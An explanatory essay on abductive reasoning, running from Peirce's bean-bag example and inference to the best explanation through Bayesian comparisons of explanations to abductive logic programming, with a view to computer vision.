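# Abductive reasoning by machines, and its use in computer vision

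## What abduction is, and how it differs from deduction and induction

Abductive reasoning, or abduction, is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. For example, someone steps outside in the morning, finds the street wet and the roofs dry, and concludes that a water truck has passed. They did not see the truck, but it would explain why only the street is wet, whereas rain would have wetted the roofs too. Physicians reason this way from symptoms to a disease, and detectives from traces to a culprit, although Sherlock Holmes calls it deduction.

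The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the term, after a Greek word in Aristotle, and treated abduction as a separate kind of inference from deduction and induction. Researchers in artificial intelligence later adopted it, notably for programs that diagnose faults and diseases. It suits computer vision, the part of the field that deals with images and video, because a photograph often shows the traces of an event, such as a puddle or an overturned chair, but not the event itself.

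### Rule, case and result

In his August 1878 essay *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, Peirce used a bag of beans to distinguish the kinds of inference. At the time, he called abduction "hypothesis". His example consists of a rule (every bean in this bag is white), a case (this handful came from this bag) and a result (this handful is white). Any two of these statements can serve as premises, and the kind of inference depends on which one is the conclusion.

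| Inference | Premises | Conclusion | What the conclusion adds | Can it be false if the premises are true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule and case | Result: the handful is white | Nothing | No |
| Induction | Case and result | Rule: every bean in the bag is white | A claim about beans nobody has looked at | Yes, there may be black beans lower down |
| Abduction | Rule and result | Case: the handful came from this bag | A claim about where the handful came from | Yes, another bag may also hold white beans |

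Deduction only draws out what the premises already contain. Peirce allowed it to include reasoning about probabilities. If two thirds of the beans in a bag are white, it follows with certainty that a bean drawn at random has a two-thirds chance of being white. Induction infers from a sample to the whole, so if two thirds of a handful are white, then probably about two thirds of the bag is too. The conclusion is the same kind of fact as the evidence, the colour of beans, and it depends on the handful being a fair sample.

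Peirce illustrated abduction by imagining that he walks into a room with several bags of different beans and sees a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds one bag that holds only white beans, and he guesses that the handful came from it. The guess concerns an event, someone reaching into the bag, that he could not discover by looking at the beans' colours. For Peirce, the most important difference was that induction extends what we have observed to similar cases, while abduction infers facts of another kind, often ones that nobody could observe directly. His example was Napoleon. We believe Napoleon existed because we cannot otherwise account for the documents and monuments we have, and finding more documents would not make that belief a generalisation from observed Napoleons.

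Peirce thought that this reach makes abduction weaker, and that it often leaves us merely surmising. But he also gave a case in which it is strong. Suppose an anonymous text is written on a torn sheet of paper. A search of the suspected author's desk, which only he could open, uncovers a scrap whose torn edge fits the sheet in all its irregularities. The inference that he wrote the text has the same form as the one about the beans, but few people would doubt it, because two torn edges hardly ever match by accident.

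He had another way of arriving at a hypothesis. Suppose that most beans in the bag are white, but the handful on the table has hardly any white ones. Then the handful probably came from another bag. Similarly, rain wets roofs and the roofs in the street are dry, so we reject the rain hypothesis. If the rule that rain wets roofs has no exceptions, this step is deduction. In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton (2000) makes the corresponding point about experiments, that a result that strictly contradicts a hypothesis proves it false, but no set of data proves a general hypothesis true.

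Peirce warned that the step can mislead when the rule holds only in most cases. Suppose just one bean in the handful is white, and every other bag in the room holds only black beans. The handful must then have come from the mostly white bag, even though such a draw is unlikely. To judge the evidence against a hypothesis, one also has to consider what the alternatives would predict.

### Peirce's schema

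In 1903, in lectures at Harvard, Peirce put abduction into a more general form, with no bag and no syllogism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, a supplement by the philosopher Igor Douven, treats it as his schematic characterisation of the inference. Slightly reworded, it runs:

> Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
> If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
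> So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Here C is the wet street under dry roofs, and A is the passing of a water truck.

If the last line is changed to "so A is true" and the whole is read as a deduction, the argument becomes "if A, then C; C; therefore A." Logicians call this fallacy affirming the consequent. It is invalid because C can be true when A is false. Every passing water truck leaves a wet street, but so does a burst main. If the main has burst and no truck has come, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

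The last line of Peirce's own schema avoids the charge by claiming much less. Frank Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, an overview of the philosophical literature, points out that the same C can give reason to suspect both A and a rival B that is incompatible with A. The schema does not even license the conclusion that A is probable. Any further force an abduction has must come from outside its logical form, from how A compares with the other available explanations.

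The word "surprising" also matters, because not every fact calls for an explanation. In a week of steady rain nobody asks why the street is wet, but dry roofs would be puzzling. Philosophers have tried to say in general which facts call for an explanation, but Cabrera finds no attempt satisfactory. Improbability alone is not enough, since any particular person's lottery win is very improbable, yet somebody has to win and the win needs no special explanation. Evelyn Adams won the New Jersey lottery in 1985 and again in 1986, and people still disagree about whether that calls for an explanation or was a coincidence. Cabrera suggests that knowing when to ask for an explanation is partly a practical skill that people acquire with experience.

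### Forming a hypothesis and accepting one

Peirce used the term abduction mainly for the forming of hypotheses. He called it "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea", and he left the testing of hypotheses to deduction and induction. In the truck example, abduction suggests the truck as the explanation. Deduction derives what else should be true if that explanation is right, for instance that the wet strip follows the carriageway and that parked cars are splashed only on their lower halves. Induction tests these predictions against observation, and the hypothesis is judged by how many of them hold up.

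The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema cannot produce new ideas, as Peirce wanted it to. Hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Frankfurt then considered a more charitable reading, on which abduction filters hypotheses, passing on for testing those that would make C a matter of course. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact, and a filter that admits infinitely many is of little use. Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is not convinced by this second objection. A hypothesis may entail a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, and if "a matter of course" means a satisfactory explanation, only a handful may pass. The first objection seems harder to answer, because the schema describes what happens to a hypothesis after someone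 has thought of it.

Gilbert Harman gave abduction its other main sense in "The Inference to the Best Explanation" (1965). He argued that several hypotheses will usually explain the same evidence, so one must be able to reject the others before inferring any one of them. In his definition, which Cabrera quotes, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Harman took this to be roughly what others had called abduction. In a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he lists "abduction" among half a dozen older names and prefers his own because he thinks the others have misleading connotations.

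Harman's definition adds a premise to Peirce's schema, the comparison with rival hypotheses, and has a much stronger conclusion. Later writers have kept the comparison but often weakened the conclusion. Josephson and Josephson, in a 1994 formulation that Cabrera sets out, conclude only that the best explanation is probably true. Others draw a still weaker conclusion, that explaining the evidence well gives a hypothesis some support, which may or may not be enough for belief.

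Several scholars of Peirce think Harman was wrong to equate abduction with inference to the best explanation. Daniel Campos (2011), in *On the distinction between Peirce's abduction and Lipton's inference to the best explanation*, argues that this conflates abduction with induction, which for Peirce had different aims. William McAuliffe (2015) describes Peirce's abduction as generating hypotheses and selecting which to test, rather than deciding which explanation to regard as true. Peirce himself contributed to the confusion. In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), he recalled that abduction had first struck him as "framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts", and that a later preoccupation with induction had made him forget what was distinctive about it.

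Much of this dispute is about intellectual ancestry, but the part with consequences is about what a good explanation justifies. On Peirce's view, the water truck explanation is a reason to check the parked cars, whereas on Harman's we can be justified in believing it immediately if it is sufficiently better than its rivals.

Lipton joined the two activities in one account, in which people infer "the best of the available competing explanations", provided the best one is good enough. He included "available" because people can only compare explanations they have thought of. He included "competing" because someone can accept several explanations at once when they are compatible, for example that the truck passed and that the council has changed its cleaning schedule. He required the best explanation to be good enough because scientists sometimes consider every hypothesis they have and accept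 none.

In the 2004 edition of his book on the subject, Lipton described how a reasoner's background beliefs supply a short list of plausible explanations, rather than every possible one or a random selection. The reasoner then picks the one that would explain the evidence best. What makes an explanation better, whether simplicity, scope or fit with what is already known, is a large and separate question.

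Abduction, taken as the whole process of going from an observation to an accepted hypothesis, has two stages. Generation proposes hypotheses, and selection compares them and picks the best. Either stage can fail without the other. Someone who sees a wet street and dry roofs, but has never heard of water trucks, may sensibly settle on a neighbour with a garden hose as the best explanation they can think of. Someone else may think of the truck and still prefer a freak shower that missed the roofs. Machines can fail in the same ways, and a test that offers a machine two ready-made explanations examines only selection, while one that asks for an explanation in its own words also examines generation.

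The discovery of Neptune shows how much can depend on generating a new explanation, which comparing existing ones cannot do. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted for a solar system of seven planets. One explanation was that Newton was wrong, but his theory had been so successful that this was hard to believe. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that there was an eighth planet, which nobody had observed, and astronomers found it soon afterwards.

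Bas van Fraassen, a critic of inference to the best explanation, objected that selection only returns the best of the hypotheses that generation has supplied, which may be "the best of a bad lot". To trust the result, we must assume that the true explanation is usually among those we have thought of. Douven argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) that this assumption is presumably unreasonable, since we hardly ever consider all the potential explanations. Defenders such as Lipton reply that background knowledge does most of the filtering before any comparison starts, so the short list is much better than a random one.

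Background knowledge can also keep the true explanation off the short list. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light is in some sense made of particles, in order to explain the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal). Nearly all physicists rejected the idea for about twenty years because they were committed to the wave theory. Cabrera, who tells this story, concludes only that reasoning from background assumptions is fallible, like all non-deductive reasoning. That seems a fair defense of science in general, but for a particular reasoner and kind of problem, we can count how often the short list contains the true explanation.

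### Why new evidence can overturn an abduction

A conclusion is defeasible if new evidence could overturn it while all the old evidence stands. Deductive conclusions are never defeasible, because premises that entail a conclusion still entail it when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Someone who rejects a deduced conclusion must therefore reject at least one of the premises.

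Abduction lacks this property. In Douven's example, Tim and Harry have had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Someone now reports seeing them jogging together, and the best explanation is that they have made up. Then it emerges that they are former business partners who still have financial matters to discuss. The conclusion that they made up is no longer justified, even though the original facts are still true. The initial inference was reasonable, but abduction depends on comparing explanations, and the new fact makes a rival explanation more plausible.

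The street example works the same way. Learning on a Sunday that the trucks do not run on Sundays directly weakens the truck hypothesis. Learning that a main has burst up the hill leaves the truck as plausible in itself as before but adds a strong competitor. A third report, that the water from the main is draining down a different street, would strengthen the truck hypothesis again. Because a conclusion can fall and then recover, a reasoner who keeps only the winning hypothesis is poorly prepared for the next report.

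A defeasible inference can still be strong. The matching torn paper makes a very strong case against the owner of the desk, but that case would fail if someone showed that a second person had a key. Induction is also defeasible, since a single black bean would disprove the belief that every bean in the bag is white.

### Two meanings of "induction"

The word "induction" has a narrow and a broad meaning, and whether abduction counts as induction depends on which one a writer is using. Lipton uses it broadly, for any inference whose premises do not guarantee the conclusion. In this sense abduction is a kind of induction, and the inference to the water truck is inductive. Peirce used the word narrowly, for generalising from cases, and his contrast between induction and abduction makes sense only with that meaning.

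Douven, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes abduction from induction by whether the inference appeals to explanation. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, one may infer that Louise speaks both. This is induction because only a frequency supports it. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may conclude that all elephants are grey, because that would best explain these observations. The evidence is again statistical, but Douven counts the inference as abductive because the reasoner appeals to explanation.

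Harman held that a sound generalisation is always an inference to the best explanation, whether or not the reasoner notices. A handful of white beans supports "every bean in this bag is white" only if that hypothesis explains the handful better than its rivals do, such as the hypothesis that someone put a layer of white beans on top. On his view, narrow induction is a special case of abduction, which nearly reverses the broad usage.

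For judging a machine, Douven's criterion matters more than which of them is more basic. A program might answer "a water truck" because wet streets and water trucks often occur together in the data it has processed, which would be closer to the inference about Louise. It might instead have used the roofs to decide between a truck and rain. The answer would be the same either way, so we could distinguish the two processes only by changing the scene, for example by making the roofs wet.

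### From sentences to images

Peirce thought that even describing what we see involves abduction. Looking out of his window at an azalea in bloom, he remarked that the azalea was already an interpretation of what he saw, and that putting a sight into words at all was an abduction. If he was right, a program that labels a photograph "wet street" has already made a small abduction. Most people would reserve the word for inferring something the photograph does not show, such as what made the street wet.

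Most systems that now attempt this step are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network whose basic training is to predict the next word or word fragment in large amounts of text, and it writes by repeating that prediction. A vision-language model takes images or video as well as text, so a user can show it a photograph of a wet street under dry roofs and ask what happened.

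## What makes one explanation better than another

Rain, a water truck, a burst main and a neighbour with a garden hose would each explain a wet street. One way to choose among them is to compare how probable each is given everything we have seen, which we can calculate using Bayes's rule.

The calculation needs two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is how probable the hypothesis was before the observations. The likelihood is how probable the observations are if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the sum of the products for all the rival hypotheses, gives the posterior, which is how probable the hypothesis is after the observations:

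$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}$$

Here $E$ is what we observed and $H_i$ is one of the hypotheses, which should cover every possibility and be mutually exclusive. The sum in the denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so the products in the numerators determine the ranking.

### The wet street in numbers

Suppose it rains on one night in five and a water truck passes on one night in fifty. Either would leave the street wet in the morning with probability 0.95. Multiplying each hypothesis's initial probability by 0.95 gives 0.19 for rain and 0.019 for the truck, so rain is ten times as probable. The ratio was the same before anyone looked at the street, because both hypotheses predict a wet street equally well.

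Then we look up and see that the roofs are dry. If rain wet the street, the roofs would be dry by morning perhaps one time in a hundred. They would be dry nine times in ten if a truck wet the street, and wet from heavy dew the rest of the time.

| | Rain | Water truck | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.02 | Rain, 10 to 1 |
| Times probability of a wet street | 0.19 | 0.019 | Rain, 10 to 1 |
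| Times probability of dry roofs | 0.0019 | 0.0171 | Truck, 9 to 1 |

Rain starts out ten times as probable as the truck, but dry roofs are 90 times as probable after a truck as after rain, so the truck becomes the more probable explanation.

Ranking the hypotheses by likelihood alone can put a different one first. Suppose a film crew hosed down the road for a night scene. Film crews do this thoroughly and leave the roofs alone, so let the likelihood of a wet street under dry roofs be 1. For the truck it is 0.95 times 0.9, or 0.855, so the film crew has a slightly higher likelihood. But if a crew films in this street on one night in ten thousand, the product of its prior and likelihood is only 0.0001, and the truck is 171 times as probable.

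According to *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems* (2013), most early work on explanation in probabilistic computer programs was based on the idea that the best explanation is the most probable state of the world given the evidence. Many philosophers think that more than probability determines which explanation is best.

### Simplicity, scope and other virtues

People seldom have such numbers, so they defend an explanation by calling it simple or pointing out how much it explains. Harman, who defined inference to the best explanation, mentioned simplicity, plausibility, explanatory scope and freedom from ad hoc elements, but he declined to elaborate on them, as Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) note in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models. Philosophers usually add coherence with what we already accept, and call all of these the theoretical virtues.

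For the wet street, one water truck is a simpler explanation than a hose at one end and a leaking pipe at the other. The truck has more scope than rain if it also accounts for the splashed lower halves of the parked cars. It coheres with the knowledge that the council owns water trucks. An explanation is ad hoc if somebody has patched it just to fit the awkward fact, for instance by claiming that it did rain, but tarpaulins covered all the roofs and someone removed them before dawn.

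Douven warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that nobody yet understands these virtues particularly well. The philosopher of science Ronald Giere claimed that they have no real content and serve only as rhetoric in science. Bayes's rule does give several of them a definite meaning, though. Adding the tarpaulins raises the likelihood of dry roofs under rain from 0.01 to nearly 1, about a hundredfold. But if tarpaulins are used this way on only one rainy night in ten thousand, the patched hypothesis is about a hundred times less probable than plain rain. A patch makes a theory worse when it lowers the prior by a larger factor than it raises the likelihood. Adding an assumption can be good science when the assumption is fairly probable in itself, as an eighth planet was.

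Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, work this out more generally. They take the logarithm of Bayes's rule, which turns its products into sums, and match each term with something that people value in explanations:

- Descriptiveness is how well the hypothesis predicts each fact taken separately.
- Co-explanation is how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated.
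- Simplicity belongs to the prior, along with other merits that a hypothesis has before any data arrive.
- The rest of the prior depends on the context, such as whether the town owns a truck.

Co-explanation, the least familiar of these, is the support a hypothesis gains by connecting the facts it explains. Suppose that if a truck passed in the night, the road has a one-half chance of still being wet in the morning, and the gutter has the same chance of still running. If the two were unrelated, we would see both with probability 0.25. But both depend on how recently the truck passed, so they tend to occur together, say with probability 0.45. This connection multiplies the likelihood of the truck hypothesis by 1.8.

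On this account, some bad reasoning comes from giving good criteria the wrong weights. A conspiracy theory has a great deal of co-explanation because it links visible events to one another, but it does so by postulating many hidden connections. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that its believers give too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity.

A Bayesian reading does not settle how much simplicity should count. "A truck passed" must be at least as probable as "a truck passed and a pipe leaked", because the longer claim includes the shorter one. But one cause is not necessarily more probable than two others if the single cause is rare. A patient may well be more likely to have two common illnesses than one rare disease.

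### The likeliest explanation and the one that would explain most

Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest". The likeliest is the most probable given the evidence, meaning the one with the highest posterior probability rather than the highest likelihood. The loveliest is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. In his example, the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power" is almost certainly true but explains hardly anything. Conspiracy theories often have the opposite problem, since they would explain a lot if they were true but are improbable.

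Lipton thought that if "best" meant only "most likely", inference to the best explanation would amount to advice to believe whatever is most probable, with no help in finding out what that is. He therefore made the bolder claim that people use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its likeliness, and are often right to. Much of the dispute about abduction is about whether this claim is true.

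Katrina Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, points out that philosophers have treated two different instructions as one. The first is to favour the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true, and the second is to favour the hypothesis that has most of the theoretical virtues, including plausibility. She argues that inference to the best explanation cannot do both. The film crew example shows how the two can conflict, since that story would explain the scene very well if true but was implausible from the start.

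Formal measures of explanatory power have the same feature. In 1960, I. J. Good proposed measuring how well a hypothesis explains the evidence by the logarithm of $P(E \mid H)/P(E)$, and Karl Popper had already built a similar measure from the same two quantities. Because $P(E)$ is the same for all rival hypotheses, both measures rank them by likelihood alone and would put the film crew ahead of the truck.

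In a related objection, van Fraassen argued that a better explanation must be more informative, and that a more informative claim cannot be more probable because it has more ways of being false. For example, "something wetted the street and missed the roofs" must be at least as probable as "a water truck passed". Douven replies that this is obvious only when one hypothesis implies the other. Special relativity is usually considered a better explanation than Lorentz's ether theory, but the two make the same predictions, and it is unclear in what sense relativity has more ways of being false.

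His reply seems right about rival theories, but the objection still matters in practice. A reasoner who can choose how specific to be and wants only the highest probability will always do best by being vague. To compare explanations by probability, we have to state them at about the same level of detail.

### The best of a bad lot

The nine-to-one odds compare the truck only with rain, so they stay the same however probable other causes are, but the truck's posterior does not. On the figures above, 78 nights in a hundred have neither rain nor the truck, and the street might still be wet on some of them for a reason nobody has thought of. If this happens on one such night in a hundred, and the roofs are then dry 95 times in a hundred, the truck's posterior is about 0.65. It is 0.87 if unknown causes wet the street on one such night in a thousand, and 0.31 if they do so on one in twenty, which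 makes "something else" twice as probable as the truck.

These figures quantify the "bad lot" objection, which van Fraassen made in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Stathis Psillos objected in 1996 that van Fraassen was asking for proof that no error was possible. *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (1997), by Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, answered that he was asking for much less. Anyone who uses inference to the best explanation needs some reason to think that the truth is more likely to be among the candidate explanations than outside them. Psillos, like Lipton, appealed to background knowledge, meaning the theories that scientists already accept. The paper replied that the better-known arguments for believing those theories true all depend on inference to the best explanation, the rule in dispute.

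Van Fraassen had argued that any chosen theory is very improbable, because it is just a random member of a probably infinite class of equally good explanations, most of which nobody has thought of. Ladyman and colleagues also concede that he seems to overstate his case, because he does not show that all these rivals exist. They stress that he is arguing against a rule that would compel belief. Someone who comes to believe something because it explains the facts well need not be irrational, but van Fraassen thinks it is irrational to make this a rule.

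Lipton suggested closing the gap by adding the hypothesis that none of the others is true, so that the list covers every possibility. But this hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so it has no clear likelihood. In the street example, its likelihood had to be guessed, and changing the guess moved the truck's posterior from 0.87 to 0.31.

Others weaken the rule instead. Lipton and Alan Musgrave require the best explanation to also be good enough, although Douven notes that we still lack a criterion for this. Theo Kuipers concludes only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its listed rivals. Kevin Davey argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the rule. That seems a fair defence of the principle, but a particular reasoner still cannot tell from it whether their own list is a bad one.

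### Extra credit and sure losses

Van Fraassen's other main objection concerns a rule that first applies Bayes's rule and then gives the best explanation extra probability for being the best. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bags someone draws a bean from. Two thirds of the beans in bag A and one third of those in bag B are white. For a white bean, the prior times the likelihood is 1/3 for A and 1/6 for B, so Bayes's rule gives A a posterior of 2/3. Adding a bonus of 1/6 to A for being the better explanation gives 1/2 against 1/6, which raises A's posterior to 3/4.

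A bookmaker who knows that the person reasons this way can make them lose £1 whatever the colour of the bean. Before the draw, the person makes two bets that look fair to them. They sell the bookmaker, for £16, a ticket that pays £24 if the bag is A, and the sale is cancelled if the bean is black. They also bet £1 at even odds that the bean will be white. If it is black, they lose only the £1 bet. If it is white, they win £1, but they now think the ticket is worth three quarters of £24 and are willing to buy it back for £18, which loses them £2 on the ticket and £1 overall.

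David Lewis showed that a bookmaker can construct a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone who updates their beliefs by a rule other than Bayes's. Van Fraassen concluded that giving a hypothesis extra credit for explaining the evidence either makes no difference, because the result agrees with Bayes's rule, or makes the reasoner incoherent.

One reply is that a person who sees the loss coming can refuse the last bet. In 1999 Douven described a way of combining an explanation-based rule with decision rules that avoids the loss. A more important reply, which Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms made in the early 1990s, is that a loss in one respect may bring a gain in another. Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, compares this to eating in a restaurant, which predictably costs more than cooking at home but may still be worth it. The question is then whether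 giving extra credit to better explanations brings any gain.

Douven tested this with simulated coins. Each coin had one of eleven biases, from never landing heads to always landing heads, and the reasoners began by treating all eleven as equally probable. After every toss, one reasoner applied Bayes's rule. Another did the same but added a bonus of 0.05 to the probability of the bias closest to the frequency of heads so far. Douven ran 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses for each bias and recorded when each reasoner first gave the true bias a probability above 0.9. The reasoner with the bonus usually reached that threshold sooner. For a coin that always landed heads, it took about 14 tosses, while the other reasoner took about 23.

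The bonus adds speed but can reduce accuracy. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the chance of exactly five heads is about one in four, so three times in four the bonus goes to a false hypothesis. Douven measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth. If someone gives the truck a probability of 0.9 and rain 0.1, the penalty is 0.02 if the truck was the cause and 1.62 if rain was. The reasoner with the bonus had slightly worse average scores for most coin biases, though the differences were not statistically significant.

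To weigh speed against accuracy, Douven simulated doctors in intensive care. Each patient's condition had one of eleven possible values, and the doctor received one test result per time step while the patient's risk of death rose. A doctor treated the patient as soon as the probability of one hypothesis passed 0.9. The right treatment lowered the risk and a wrong one raised it. Each run began with 200 doctors. A quarter used Bayes's rule, a quarter used a fixed bonus, and the others used bonuses proportional to Good's or Popper's measure of explanatory power. After every doctor had treated 100 patients, the better half stayed, and each of them was copied. Over 100 runs of 100 generations, the doctors who used Bayes's rule always died out. In the last generation, patients of the fixed-bonus doctors survived with probability 0.873, against 0.872 for Popper's measure and 0.871 for Good's. When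 Douven changed how the risk grew with time, Popper's measure did best.

These results depend on every doctor being told to treat at 0.9. The patients came from the same even spread of conditions that the doctors assumed at the start, so no doctor could do better on average than one who used Bayes's rule and also chose the best moment to stop testing. The bonus helped because it made doctors act sooner, in a setting where waiting for 0.9 was too slow. Douven replies that studies of clinical practice find that physicians do decide by thresholds. The simulations therefore give good reason to think that such a bonus can help reasoners whose decision rules are crude, but they do not show that Bayes's rule is a worse way to weigh evidence.

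Similar evidence comes from a less artificial problem. *Assessing Inference to the Best Explanation Posteriors* (De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes, 2025) used explanation-based updating to estimate the parameters of simulated economies. This method beat the Bayesian approach most of the time, though results varied with the circumstances and the measure of success.

### How people judge explanations

A more conciliatory view, held by Lipton, Samir Okasha and others, is that people use the virtues to estimate priors and likelihoods that they could not otherwise quantify. Few of us know how often film crews hose down streets, but we can tell that this explanation is elaborate and fits badly with what we know of the neighbourhood. On this view, the virtues supply inputs to Bayes's rule rather than compete with it. A modest Bayesian might reply that we should not apply the rule at all when we cannot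 estimate the numbers and cannot expect further evidence to correct our guesses. That may suit a scientist who can wait, but it does not help a doctor or a driver who has to act now.

Experiments show that people use such criteria, and sometimes misuse them. In a 2007 study, Tania Lombrozo asked people to diagnose aliens by choosing between a simple explanation and a more probable complicated one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo read her results as a preference for descriptiveness minus a fixed penalty for complexity, which is what a term in the prior would produce. But the penalty can be far too large, since Douven reports that in some situations Lombrozo's participants grossly overrated the probability of the simpler explanation.

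People also seem to dislike explanations that predict things nobody has checked. When participants in another study were asked why Lois painted her nails in the shower, they tended to prefer "she is afraid of spilling nail polish on her antique bathroom rug" over the explanation that she is obsessive-compulsive. The disorder would also predict many other habits, which nobody had looked for. Unchecked predictions are not evidence against a hypothesis, so this preference looks like a bias, unless participants thought the disorder was less common than a worry about a rug.

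Douven and Jonah Schupbach tested the conciliatory view more directly in 2015. They showed each participant two urns of 40 balls, one with 30 black and 10 white, the other with 15 black and 25 white. A coin toss decided which urn the experimenter drew from, out of sight. After each of ten draws, participants rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and how probable it was that the experimenter had chosen the first urn. The correct probabilities combined with the difference between the two explanation ratings predicted participants' probability estimates much better than the correct probabilities alone. Priors and likelihoods were available, because participants could look at a picture of the urns' contents at any time, but they may still have relied on their sense of a good explanation in place of arithmetic that few people can do in their heads. Douven later reanalyzed the data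 and found that people who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate.

### When a machine must give one answer

A program that has to answer "what made the street wet?" must take a position on these disputes. If it follows Bayes's rule and returns the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, it answers "a water truck". Under the middle guess about unknown causes, that answer has a probability of 0.65, which is a good reason to report the probability along with the answer.

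The bad-lot argument applies to any program that must always choose one explanation. In *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations*, Schupbach connects the objection to the assumption that exactly one explanation must follow from the evidence, and he allows for agnostic conclusions and for accepting several explanations jointly. Lipton's and Musgrave's condition also lets a program withhold judgment. With a threshold of, say, 0.8, it would output "unknown" here. Under Kuipers's version, it would conclude only that the truck is a better explanation than rain. Van Fraassen need not object to a program that prints its best guess, as long as nobody treats the output as a reason to believe the guess.

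A program that gives extra credit for explanation may choose a different hypothesis, depending on how it awards the credit. If the fixed bonus of 0.05 from the coin simulations went to the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, the film crew's score would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0501, well above the truck's 0.0171. The proportional bonus that Douven built from Popper's measure raises a hypothesis's score by at most a quarter at the sizes he used, so the truck would stay far ahead.

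Programs also depart from Bayes's rule for reasons unrelated to explanation. According to *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026), modern machine learning does so routinely. One common departure, the tempered posterior, raises the likelihood to some power, which makes evidence count for more or less than it would under the ordinary rule. With a power of one half, the factor of 90 from the dry roofs shrinks to about 9.5, slightly less than rain's tenfold lead, so the program would answer "rain".

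## Finding explanations with rules and probabilities

The wet-street calculations began with a list of causes written by a person. From the 1970s on, artificial intelligence researchers wrote programs that generate such a list from general rules about what causes what.

### Abduction as a problem in logic

The usual definition, which Kakas, Kowalski and Toni (1998) give in *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, starts from a theory $T$ (the rules), a set $A$ of assumptions that the program may make, and the observations $O$. An explanation is a set $E$ of assumptions from $A$ that meets two conditions:

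$$T \cup E \models O \qquad\text{and}\qquad T \cup E \text{ is consistent}$$

The symbol $\models$ means "entails": whenever $T$ and $E$ are true, $O$ must be true as well. Consistency means that $T$ and $E$ can all be true together. For the street, let $T$ contain four rules:

- If it rained, the street is wet.
- If a water truck passed, the street is wet.
- If a main burst, the street is wet.
- If it rained, the roofs are wet.

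The program may assume any combination of rain, a truck and a burst main, which gives eight possible sets of assumptions. We observe that the street is wet. Every set except the empty one entails this observation, so there are seven explanations. The three with a single cause are minimal, meaning that nothing can be removed from them without losing the entailment.

If we add to $T$ the constraint that the roofs are dry, the four explanations that include rain become inconsistent, because rain entails wet roofs. The truck, the burst main, and the two together remain, and the first two are minimal. Logic alone does not determine which of these two is correct, because the rules do not rank one above the other. The constraint also excludes rain completely, whereas under Bayes's rule dry roofs only made rain much less likely. If tarpaulins sometimes cover the roofs, somebody has to write that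 exception into the rule that rain wets roofs.

The set $A$ stops a program from giving empty explanations. Without it, "the street is wet" would count as an explanation of itself. The set also excludes causes that themselves need explaining. Someone who asks why their shoes are wet wants to hear about the rain or the truck rather than the wet street.

Whoever writes the theory must also decide whether to include each fact in it or treat the fact as an observation to explain. Had we treated the dry roofs as an observation, the program would have found no explanation, since none of the rules concludes that roofs are dry. Kakas and colleagues give the example of a bird called Tweety. If a program receives "Tweety flies" as an observation, it assumes that Tweety is a bird and can then infer that Tweety has a beak. If somebody instead adds "Tweety flies" to the theory as a fact, the program has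 nothing to explain and can no longer infer the beak.

### Abductive logic programming

A logic program is a set of rules of the form "conclusion if conditions", which a computer runs by working backwards from a question. Abductive logic programming, which Antonis Kakas and Paolo Mancarella introduced around 1990, lets such a program make assumptions. An abductive logic program has three parts:

- The program itself, whose rules can contain variables. "Street S is wet if a truck passed along S" covers every street at once.
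- The abducible predicates, which are the properties and relations that the computer may assume, such as "a truck passed along S". By convention, no rule has an abducible as its conclusion, so an explanation never contains something that the rules could explain further.
- The integrity constraints, which are conditions that no explanation may violate.

The search alternates between making assumptions and checking them. For example, if the program includes the fact that the roofs are dry and the constraint that it cannot have rained if the roofs are dry, the check rejects the assumption that it rained.

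1. The goal is to prove that the street is wet. The computer takes the first rule with that conclusion and replaces the goal with the rule's condition, rain.
2. No rule concludes that it rained, so an ordinary logic program would give up on this branch. Rain is abducible, however, so the computer assumes it.
3. The checking phase looks up every constraint that mentions rain and tries to prove the rest of it, which here is that the roofs are dry. The proof succeeds, so the assumption violates the constraint and the computer drops it.
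4. The computer returns to the goal and tries the next rule, which leads it to assume a truck. No constraint mentions trucks, so this assumption stands. If the user wants more explanations, the search continues with the burst main.

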